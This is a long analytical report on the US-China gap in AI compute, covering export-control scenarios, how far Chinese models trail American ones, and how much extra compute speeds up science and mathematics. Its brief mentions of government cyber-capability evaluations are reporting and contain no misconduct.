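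China has plenty of electricity. Even McGuire, who thinks the United States has a growing lead in AI hardware, accepts that China equals or surpasses it in electricity generation. Beijing has also increased energy subsidies for data centres, according to an opinion article in the DC Journal. The ample supply and the subsidies help China use inefficient chips. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Huawei's older Ascend 910B does less than half as much arithmetic per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B300. But even at that efficiency, all of Huawei's output for 2026 would need only about a gigawatt, so China cannot turn its surplus electricity into compute without more chips.

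A shortage of electricity in the United States would narrow the gap measured by where chips are located, since fewer new chips would be installed there. The gap measured by who owns the chips would narrow much less if American companies installed them in the Gulf or elsewhere instead.

Chinese companies also have less money to spend. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips, while Brookings treats limited capital as a separate constraint. If Brookings is right, lifting export controls would close less of the gap than either side of the debate expects.

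### Two policies and their effect by 2030

In December 2026, Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, estimated how two American policies would affect the gap between all compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. One, a transactional policy, would let Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. The other, a strict policy, would enforce the controls on renting and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium Group considered each policy under both weak and strong growth in Chinese chip production.

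| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, it leaves a gap more than three times as wide as the transactional policy does if Chinese factories do badly, and less than twice as wide if they do well.

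The strong case may overestimate how much China narrows the gap. For the ratio to fall from 12 to 5 in three years, the United States would have to add less than five times as much compute as China over that period. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Nvidia would still make about seven times as much compute as Huawei, even if Nvidia's output had stopped growing in 2028. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia sells to the whole world and Huawei is not China's only producer. Rhodium Group itself expects that fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence in the White House will probably keep Washington between the two policies.

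### Whether the controls work

Supporters of strict controls want to protect the American lead while it matters most. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued in May 2026 that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. As Rhodium Group describes the argument, AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and a small lead at that point could become decisive. The United States could then slow its own development for safety without risking its lead only if China slowed too.

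The best evidence that export controls slow China is Huawei's output, which falls short largely because of controls on chipmaking tools and memory. DeepSeek has said repeatedly, most recently in December 2025, that access to compute is its biggest constraint. RAND concludes that controls have substantially slowed China by raising its costs, although officials often took months to close known loopholes.

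Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States then loses the leverage that comes from supplying it. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake. Epoch AI's production figures contradict Huang's claim, quoted in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, but his argument that controls encourage China to build its own industry has better support. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls and, by Huang's own account, 50% by May 2025. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

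Software may affect the gap as much as chip factories do. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after failing to train a model on Huawei's, even with Huawei engineers on site. Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to keep trying Huawei's chips. Epoch AI thinks their feedback could help Huawei improve its tools, although this has barely begun.

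China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. Its 2017 national AI plan named hardware as a weakness, five years before the United States restricted AI chips. IFP argues that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington allows, and China's restrictions on the H20 fit that view. But if Beijing is determined to keep American chips out, a ban on selling them also achieves less than its supporters claim.

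The United States could also sell chips to China while withholding the tools and memory China needs to make its own. Huang's case for leverage is stronger for rented chips than for sold ones, because an American cloud company can cut off a customer's access, but chips already in China would keep working if sales stopped.

If Huang is right about self-reliance, strict controls would cause Chinese chip production to succeed when it would have stayed weak under a transactional policy. In that case, Rhodium Group's figures put the gap in 2027 at 12 to 1 under strict controls and 7 to 1 under a transactional policy, and the gap in 2030 at 5 to 1 under both. Strict controls would give the United States a larger lead for a few years, but after 2030 it would face a Chinese chip industry that it could no longer hold back.

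## What a compute gap does to the quality of AI models

A country with less AI compute gets models of a given quality later than its rival. Growth rates suggest that a tenfold compute gap would cause a delay of about 7 to 17 months, but most measurements put the best Chinese models only 4 to 9 months behind the best American ones. A compute gap more directly affects how many copies of a model a country can run.

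### Converting a ratio into months

Suppose that developers in one country always train their models with a tenth of the compute that developers in another country use, and that training compute grows equally fast in both. The first country reaches its rival's present level once its own training compute has grown tenfold. In years, the delay is

$$t = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

where R is the ratio between the countries and g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts g at 5 for leading language models. A tenfold gap then takes ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years to make up, or about 17 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth rate, which makes the delay 15 to 20 months.

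Better methods shorten the delay if both countries can use them. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls to about 10 months. With Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold yearly gain, the delay falls to seven months. Epoch AI's range runs from twofold, which gives a delay of 12 months, to fiftyfold, which gives five. Efficiency gains alone would produce longer delays, but the weaker country's compute is growing too.

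The formula assumes that the ratio stays the same and that training compute keeps growing at its recent rate. The second assumption may soon fail. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and developers have kept training compute growing faster than that partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year and expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If training runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to roughly 3.6-fold, and a tenfold gap would equal 22 months of growth instead of 17.

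### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts measure the frontier lag as the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI has also used the index to compare open-weight models with closed ones, and its *Data Insights* gives a separate figure for cybersecurity.

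The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, ran its own tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested both models on 70 short hacking tasks. Dan Wang gives no method for his estimate in Freedom Frequency, so it is best read as an informed judgement.

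| Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models, all abilities | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, all abilities | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities | about 6 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking tasks | 4 to 5 |
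| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |
| Freedom Frequency, November 2026 | Leading laboratories, Wang's judgement | 6 to 9 |

CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

so it has an even chance when the two are equal. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. It then reports ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task where V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

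DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as American models that were only two months old. How large the gap appears depends largely on the choice of tests. On a public set of problems from school mathematics competitions, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can prepare a model for public tests, and the answers sometimes end up in its training data.

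CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, but it is part of a government that wants to be ahead. The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects a political agenda and notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one. CAISI later estimated a gap for GLM-5.2 that was two months shorter than its estimate for V4 Pro, which does not support a steady widening either.

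The lowest estimates came after Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the belief in a six-to-eight-month lag. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks on which Moonshot published results. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of these and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12.

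K3 did much worse at hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in browser software into working attacks. The best American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. Even if K3 is a few weeks behind on the benchmarks Moonshot chose, it could be much further behind on harder or less familiar work.

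Comparing release dates can also understate the lag. According to a reply in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, Anthropic had its Mythos model in February 2026, months before most people could use it, while Moonshot probably released its models within weeks of finishing them. Governments may care more about which models exist than about which ones the public can use.

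Comparisons of scores are harder to interpret than comparisons of dates. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reported a record low gap of around 3% in October. When both countries' models solve nearly every problem on a test, as in the mathematics competition, their scores are close even if their other abilities differ.

A constant lag in months can also mean a growing difference in ability if the leading models improve faster. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been eight points behind on Epoch AI's index, which is only four months of progress by the leading models. At Epoch AI's average rate since September 2024, 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months. The leading models seem to have sped up. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*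 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later.

### Why the lag is shorter than the ratio suggests

If efficiency improves threefold a year, the formula predicts that a tenfold compute gap causes a lag of 10 months, slightly more than most measurements show. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the predicted lag is seven months, which roughly matches the measurements. Both predictions assume that the weaker country gets the full benefit of new methods, which requires access to them.

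Methods for building AI models spread easily. *Why America Wins*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how developers learn from each other by reading papers, questioning rival models and hiring rival researchers. It predicts that compute will decide the contest between the United States and China because neither country can keep a large lead in methods for long.

The shortage of compute has also given Chinese developers a reason to use less of it. The Decoder reports that, according to a Stanford analysis, they have concentrated on efficient open-weight models, often with a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model has many groups of parameters and uses only a few for each token. For example, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token.

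Open-weight models narrow the gap in quality for most of the world because they let a country skip most of the training. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one and adapt it, so a country with almost no training compute can have a model about four months behind the best closed ones. Many open-weight models come from China, and according to the Stanford analysis, their licences now allow almost any use.

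Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, further narrows the gap in model quality. The stronger model's owner has already done the experiments and training that made those answers good, so a model trained on them needs much less compute. Wang thinks distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the lag may grow to as much as nine months.

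A distilled model can learn only from answers that the stronger model gives. The Decoder suggests that this explains Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few examples of hacking at that level. CAISI and UK AISI turned off those safeguards to test the American models, so they measured abilities that a foreign developer could hardly have copied. The explanation fits the results but does not prove that Moonshot distilled Claude.

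Renting chips abroad has also helped, although a new American rule restricts it. With threefold efficiency gains, the projected compute ratio of 11 to 1, counted by location, would mean a lag of 11 months. The ratio of 8.1 to 1, counted by use, would mean a lag of nine months.

A country can also narrow the gap by concentrating its compute in one project. AI Futures Project imagined China putting two thirds of its compute, or 10% of the world's, into one project while the largest American project had 15 to 20%. A fivefold gap between the countries would then become a gap of 1.5 to 2 times between their largest projects. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals a lag of only three to five months, close to the three to six months in the group's scenario. China's leading models still come from several competing companies, so concentration on this scale could shorten the lag in future but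 does little to explain its current length.

### DeepSeek, ByteDance and the limits of the formula

Compute is a poor predictor of the quality of an individual company's models. DeepSeek is projected to have about 35,000 B300-equivalents, and Seed, the AI laboratory of TikTok's owner ByteDance, about 350,000. With threefold efficiency gains, the formula would put Seed 10 months ahead. Yet in May 2026 CAISI called DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI's published evaluations concentrate on open-weight models, which weakens this evidence. Even so, DeepSeek would hardly have been so prominent if a tenth of the compute always meant a model 10 months behind.

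DeepSeek can compete because a single training run needs only part of a large developer's compute. A B300 has roughly 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so 35,000 B300s equal almost 90,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over a month, which is enough to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. ByteDance can run many more experiments and serve many more users, but that doesn't guarantee its best model will be better than DeepSeek's.

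The differences between final training runs can be even larger. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released four months later, took about 4.2 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as many. Grok 4 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a difference within the margin of error. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both American models speculative, but even if the Grok 4 estimate is several times too high, Kimi K2 Thinking still achieved a similar score with far less compute.

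This may be harder to repeat if training runs keep growing. RAND estimated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s. Connecting three times as many chips takes more power and much more engineering, and a small developer cannot avoid that by designing better experiments.

### Equal models, unequal numbers

Two countries with equally good models can still get very different amounts of work from them. RAND compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that, with about ten times China's compute, the United States could run ten times as many of them in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Alternatively, it could run the same number and run each one for ten times as long on a problem, although longer thinking brings diminishing returns.

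The number of AI agents a country can run depends on the model as well as the chips. An Epoch AI study, summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), estimates that nearly two billion agents could soon exist at the upper bound, but only if they run on cheap models. A country that uses its best model for every task will have far fewer.

Ten times the compute may not be enough to run ten times as many copies of a model. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model runs, and the projected ratio in bandwidth between the largest developers is only about 6.2 to 1. Models that are cheaper to run can narrow the gap further. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. If a Chinese model did the same work with half the compute,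 a tenfold lead in compute would allow only five times as many copies.

Ten times as many copies of a model can do ten times as much useful work only if there is ten times as much work worth doing and the copies can do it separately. Searching a country's software for flaws meets both conditions fairly well because each copy can check a different program, but planning a single merger does not. People also tend to assign the most valuable tasks first, so the tenth million copies may add much less value than the first million.

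Human checking can also limit output. Suppose that a company's engineers can review 200 software changes a day and its AI agents already produce 200. Ten times as many agents would leave 1,800 changes a day unreviewed. To gain much from the extra agents, the company would have to trust them or find another way to check their work. The same limit applies when models can do only part of a job. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, the verdict on whether they could automate the organisation was "not yet".

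More copies can sometimes make up for a weaker model. UK AISI and CAISI had models attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, and the two best American models in six and seven. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt by K3 has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by one of the best American models. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model tend to fail for the same reasons. The method also requires a quick way to recognise success. An attacker can tell when a break-in has worked, but a government with ten conflicting economic forecasts may not know which to believe. Extra copies also don't help if a model cannot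 do a task at all, as seems to be the case for K3 with the hardest browser attacks.

A better model can therefore multiply the advantage of having more compute. If each attempt used the same amount of compute, a country with ten times the compute and a model that succeeded six or seven times as often on the network attack could expect 60 to 70 times as many successes. It could expect only ten times as many on the school mathematics problems that both countries' models almost always solve.

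## How much faster science goes with ten times the compute

Ten times the compute speeds up science less than tenfold, because research also needs people, laboratories and time. In a field that depends equally on computing and on everything else, it would probably raise output two- or threefold, while in parts of biology it would change very little.

### A formula for research output

Economists often describe research as a process that turns two inputs into one output. A common version is

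$$Y = \left[aK^{r} + (1-a)L^{r}\right]^{1/r}$$

Y is research output, K is compute, and L is everything else, such as scientists, laboratories and clinical trials. Each equals one at the start, so K = 10 means ten times the compute. The weight a, between zero and one, measures how much output depends on compute at the start. The number r describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r).

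If a is 0.5 and L does not change, the result depends heavily on r:

| r | Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | With 100 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| inputs cannot replace each other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For r = −1, for example, output is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the last row extra compute is useless, as it would be for an observatory that takes one set of images a night and can't take more by buying computers.

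Pruet and colleagues' undersea-sensing scenario assumes that science moves ten times as fast. With these weights, that speedup would take 100 times the compute if r is near zero and about 800 times if r is −0.2. If r is −1, no amount of compute would be enough.

The same limit appears when one counts time instead of output. If a share f of a project's time is computation, and computation becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

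$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If computation takes half of a project's time, making it ten times faster makes the whole project 1.8 times faster, the same figure as for r = −1. If computation takes nine tenths of the time, the project becomes 5.3 times faster. Even infinitely fast computers would make the first project only twice as fast and the second only ten times as fast.

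The share f changes when models take over tasks such as reading papers or writing analysis software, because those tasks then depend on compute instead of people. A country that lets AI do more of its research therefore gains more from the same compute lead. How well models can do scientists' work may matter more than whether the lead is eightfold or elevenfold.

### Duplicated work and harder problems

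Ten times as much searching finds less than ten times as much, because some of the searchers find the same thing. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, use a formula that can allow for this:

$$\dot{A} = B\,K^{\beta} L^{\gamma} A^{\theta}$$

Here A is the stock of existing ideas, Ȧ is the rate at which researchers add to it, K is research capital, including computers, L is research labour, and B is a constant. If β and γ add up to less than one, doubling both capital and labour less than doubles the flow of new ideas, which could happen partly because of duplicated work. Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate their model with γ at 0.4, in line with earlier estimates. If β were also 0.4, ten times the capital would produce about 2.5 times as many new ideas, compared with 3.2 times if both exponents were 0.5.

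The exponent θ describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. At 0.5, another value Besiroglu and colleagues use, each doubling of knowledge takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before unless researchers get more resources. This slowdown affects both countries, so it does not by itself close a gap between them. But it makes promises of a century of progress in a decade less credible, because past progress relied on a research effort that kept growing. If a field has to double its effort every ten years to keep up its pace, a one-off increase to 3.2 times the effort would sustain that pace for about 17 years before the field needed more.

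### What studies of research output have measured

No study has compared two countries that differ only in compute. The available estimates come from smaller differences between projects, universities and fields.

Besiroglu and colleagues collected the computing cost and performance of 151 image-recognition models published from 2012 to 2021, and estimated each research team's skill from its members' publications. Their results imply that research using deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering, where equipment and software made up about 6% of research spending in 2020. In a simple model where the exponent on capital equals its share of spending, ten times the capital raises output by 15% at a share of 6%, and doubles it at a share of 30%. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that productivity across the economy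 would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its 70-year average if AI-based research became widespread. That figure comes from a growth model fitted to two image-recognition tasks, so for other sciences it is a projection.

Better evidence on cause and effect comes from how XSEDE, an American programme, shared out supercomputer time. Boudou and McKeon (2024), in *Innovation Under Resource Constraints*, studied 711 of its grants. Expert reviewers judged how much computing each project needed without knowing how much was available. Administrators then used a formula to cut the awards to fit the supply. Two projects with equal needs could get different amounts because one applied in a busier quarter.

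Giving a project 10 percentage points more of the computing it needed led to about 15% more papers. Raising the share from 59% to 100%, or 1.7 times as much computing, led to 60% more, so output grew almost in proportion to compute. Journal quality did not change, but each project's least-cited paper received fewer citations. The study covers only projects that received no more computing than they needed, so it cannot show what a researcher would do with ten times that amount. It also covers people who had already designed a project around a supercomputer, most often in materials research.

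Historical evidence suggests a smaller effect across whole fields. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) traced the first computers at 184 American universities between 1950 and 1970. They compared fields that had relied on hand calculation in the early 1940s with fields that had not, at universities that got their computers earlier and later. Ten years after a computer arrived, the areas of physical science that had relied more on hand calculation were publishing about 15% more than those that had relied on it less, and their papers received about 22% more citations. In the social sciences the figures were 10% and 32%.

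Those gains look modest beside the roughly 100,000-fold increase in computing speed between 1945 and 1970. They were largest where calculation had been the obstacle. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson described how to forecast the weather by calculation, but nobody could do it usefully until the first electronic computers arrived around 1950. Aldighieri and Malpassi conclude that computers mainly let scientists solve problems they already knew how to approach. A compute lead should therefore help a country most in fields with a backlog of such problems.

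Other studies show only correlations. *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities* (Apon, Ngo and colleagues, 2014) compared universities with and without their own supercomputers. Those with one produced research more efficiently in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) reports that chemistry departments with a top machine were twice as efficient as those without, and that civil engineering departments had a 35% advantage. Departments that were already strong may be more likely to get supercomputers, which would make the machines look more useful than they are.

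*Quantitative analysis of the value of investment in research facilities* (2025) covers five American research universities. Each extra 100 teraflops of computing speed (a teraflop is a trillion operations a second) was associated with about 25 more papers a year. Each extra $100,000 in salaries for staff who help researchers use the machines was associated with about 135 more. Computing speed accounted for 15% of the variation in papers and support staff for 39%. A few modern chips together reach 100 teraflops, so we shouldn't expect every such purchase today to add 25 papers a year. The comparison with staff is more useful because it suggests that universities get less from their machines without people who know how to use them.

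*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) finds that papers on large AI models tend to be cited more when the research had more total processing speed, but that some highly cited work comes from institutions with little compute. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for research on language technology.

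The studies suggest that scientific output can rise nearly in proportion to compute when a project has too little, and much more slowly once it has enough. Almost all of them measure output by papers or citations, and most concern conventional supercomputing. An AI model that proposes its own hypotheses could have a larger effect than a machine that runs a scientist's simulation.

### Mathematics, where computers can check the answers

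Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a program called a proof checker can verify an argument written in a formal language such as Lean. Most of the work can therefore run on chips, and mathematics has sped up more than any other field.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often mathematicians mention them in titles and abstracts. From 1975 to 2025, about 1% of the leading problems were solved each year. In the six months to December 2026, mathematicians and AI models solved 32 of the top 100, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and 63 of the next 200. The rate was 39 to 96 times the historical one, depending on the rank of the problems. Popularity is an imperfect measure of importance, but the increase is too large for the choice of measure to explain.

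American laboratories produced the most prominent results of the autumn. One concerns multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n tables, and by 2024 mathematicians had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI got below 2.258 in late September, reached 2.25 on October 2, and proved on November 24 that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

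Outsiders caught up with the October result within weeks. According to Maier, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and other mathematicians extended the result to more kinds of numbers. Twenty-five days after OpenAI's release, Shpilka (2026) explained the argument and wrote out a concrete algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

The day before the November result, Anthropic and OpenAI had each published a proof that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Whether they differ had been an open question since 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the proofs show no fast method exists for calculating the permanent of a large matrix. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs appeared about four hours apart and share some ideas. The two companies duplicated effort by spending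 compute on the same theorem.

The companies do not publish how much compute they used for most of these proofs. More is known about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which showed in September that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the company used as many as 10,000 AI agents. Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's figures that the agents produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. At public prices for the company's GPT-6 Astra model, 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million.

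Binder estimates that solving Navier–Stokes took 6.5 × 10²³ operations, worth about $2.7 million. Roughly 5,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that in 88 hours. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so this proof, the most expensive on Binder's list, needed about 0.3% of its capacity for four days. DeepSeek's projected compute could have run such a search many times.

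Most problems were far cheaper. Binder estimates that nine others with usable data took an average of 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations each, which would take a single H100 19 hours and cost about $110. Translating a solution into Lean cost more, about $940 on average. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain, and they leave out failed attempts, which could multiply the true cost of each success. A university department could still afford the average problem even if the estimates were a hundred times too low.

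Other countries therefore didn't find these proofs first mainly because they lacked a good enough model. A tenfold lead in compute matters in mathematics because it helps a developer build that model sooner. Once two countries have similar models, having ten times as many chips to run them brings a smaller advantage. Suppose each attempt by a model has a 50% chance of success on half of all open problems and a 1% chance on the other half. One attempt at each problem would solve about 26% of them, and ten attempts at each would solve about 55%, so ten times the compute would give a little over twice as many solutions.

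The speed at which people can understand a proof also still limits what anyone gains from it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working at Anthropic, used Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid, but understanding the argument will take people much longer.

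To find the matrix exponent, OpenAI's model proved a new limit on how efficiently a circuit can check whether all the items in a list are different. Nobody at the company noticed that this solved a problem from the 1970s until two outside mathematicians pointed it out, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*.

Few of these results have an immediate use. Maier doesn't expect the matrix result to speed up computing in practice, since it concerns tables far larger than any computer handles. According to Quanta Magazine, the VP and VNP proofs interest mostly complexity theorists. Mathematical discoveries relevant to encryption could matter much sooner.

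### Biology, medicine and materials

Biologists have also seen large speed-ups, but only in parts of their work. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two AI systems that propose hypotheses and analyse data: Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both did in hours what would normally take a team weeks or months, and Robin identified a candidate treatment for a common cause of blindness. Early users estimate that FutureHouse's later system, Kosmos, does six months of research in a day, but this counts only desk work, not experiments.

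Laboratory biologists spend most of a project waiting for things other than computation. Blekhman lists 12 to 18 months to get a grant, years to recruit patients for a study, and many months to breed mice with the right genes. Some mice then have to grow old before they show the disease. Ethics committees have to approve the work, and hospitals and universities negotiate over access to data. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them ten times as fast shortens the project by 4.5%, and doing them a hundred times as fast shortens it by just under 5%.

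Experimental capacity also affects which ideas scientists test. A reader of Blekhman's essay noted that Robin had proposed an experiment with cells taken directly from the retina, but that the laboratory used a standard cell line because it was faster and easier to get. If models propose candidates faster than laboratories can test them, scientists will test a shrinking fraction and rely more on the models' rankings.

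The start-up Capable wants to remove these delays. It says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got approval for its procedures in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. In terms of the formula, Capable increased L to match its K. A country with a compute lead would have to do the same across its hospitals and laboratories, which takes much longer than installing chips.

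Compute can also help experimental science by making each experiment more likely to succeed, which Amdahl's law leaves out. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) divides research into asking questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the total. Suppose a laboratory can test 1,000 compounds a year and one in a hundred works. If better models raise the success rate to one in fifty, the laboratory finds 20 useful compounds a year instead of 10 without testing any faster.

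AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best example of a design aid that spares scientists experiments. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But predicting a protein's shape is an early step in developing a drug, and researchers must still test the drug in patients for long enough to learn whether it works. Agrawal and colleagues expect larger gains where data are plentiful, as in much of biology, than in areas of physics where scientists rarely observe anything existing theory cannot explain.

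Chemistry and materials science are in between. Researchers can simulate many materials, but they still have to make and test the result. Materials research is the most common field in the XSEDE data, where more computing led to more papers. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI had begun to show promise in the search for higher-temperature superconductors, but that nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. That tenfold speedup would require models that predict experimental results well enough for scientists to skip most experiments.

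### Will faster research mean faster progress?

The most optimistic forecasts come from people who sell AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts that biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks designing a drug could take months, or even weeks, instead of years. MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) also expects AI to speed up science but is "cautiously ambivalent" about the size of the effect.

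Pruet and colleagues summarise several arguments for large gains that do not depend on trusting these companies. A model can combine findings from fields whose specialists never read each other's work, recheck old results continuously, and eventually run the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment. Mathematics shows that such gains can arrive within months once a model is good enough. The economist Daron Acemoglu left AI's effect on science out of a 2024 forecast because large advances within ten years seemed unlikely to him. After the proofs of 2026, that assumption no longer holds for mathematics, but it could still be right for medicine.

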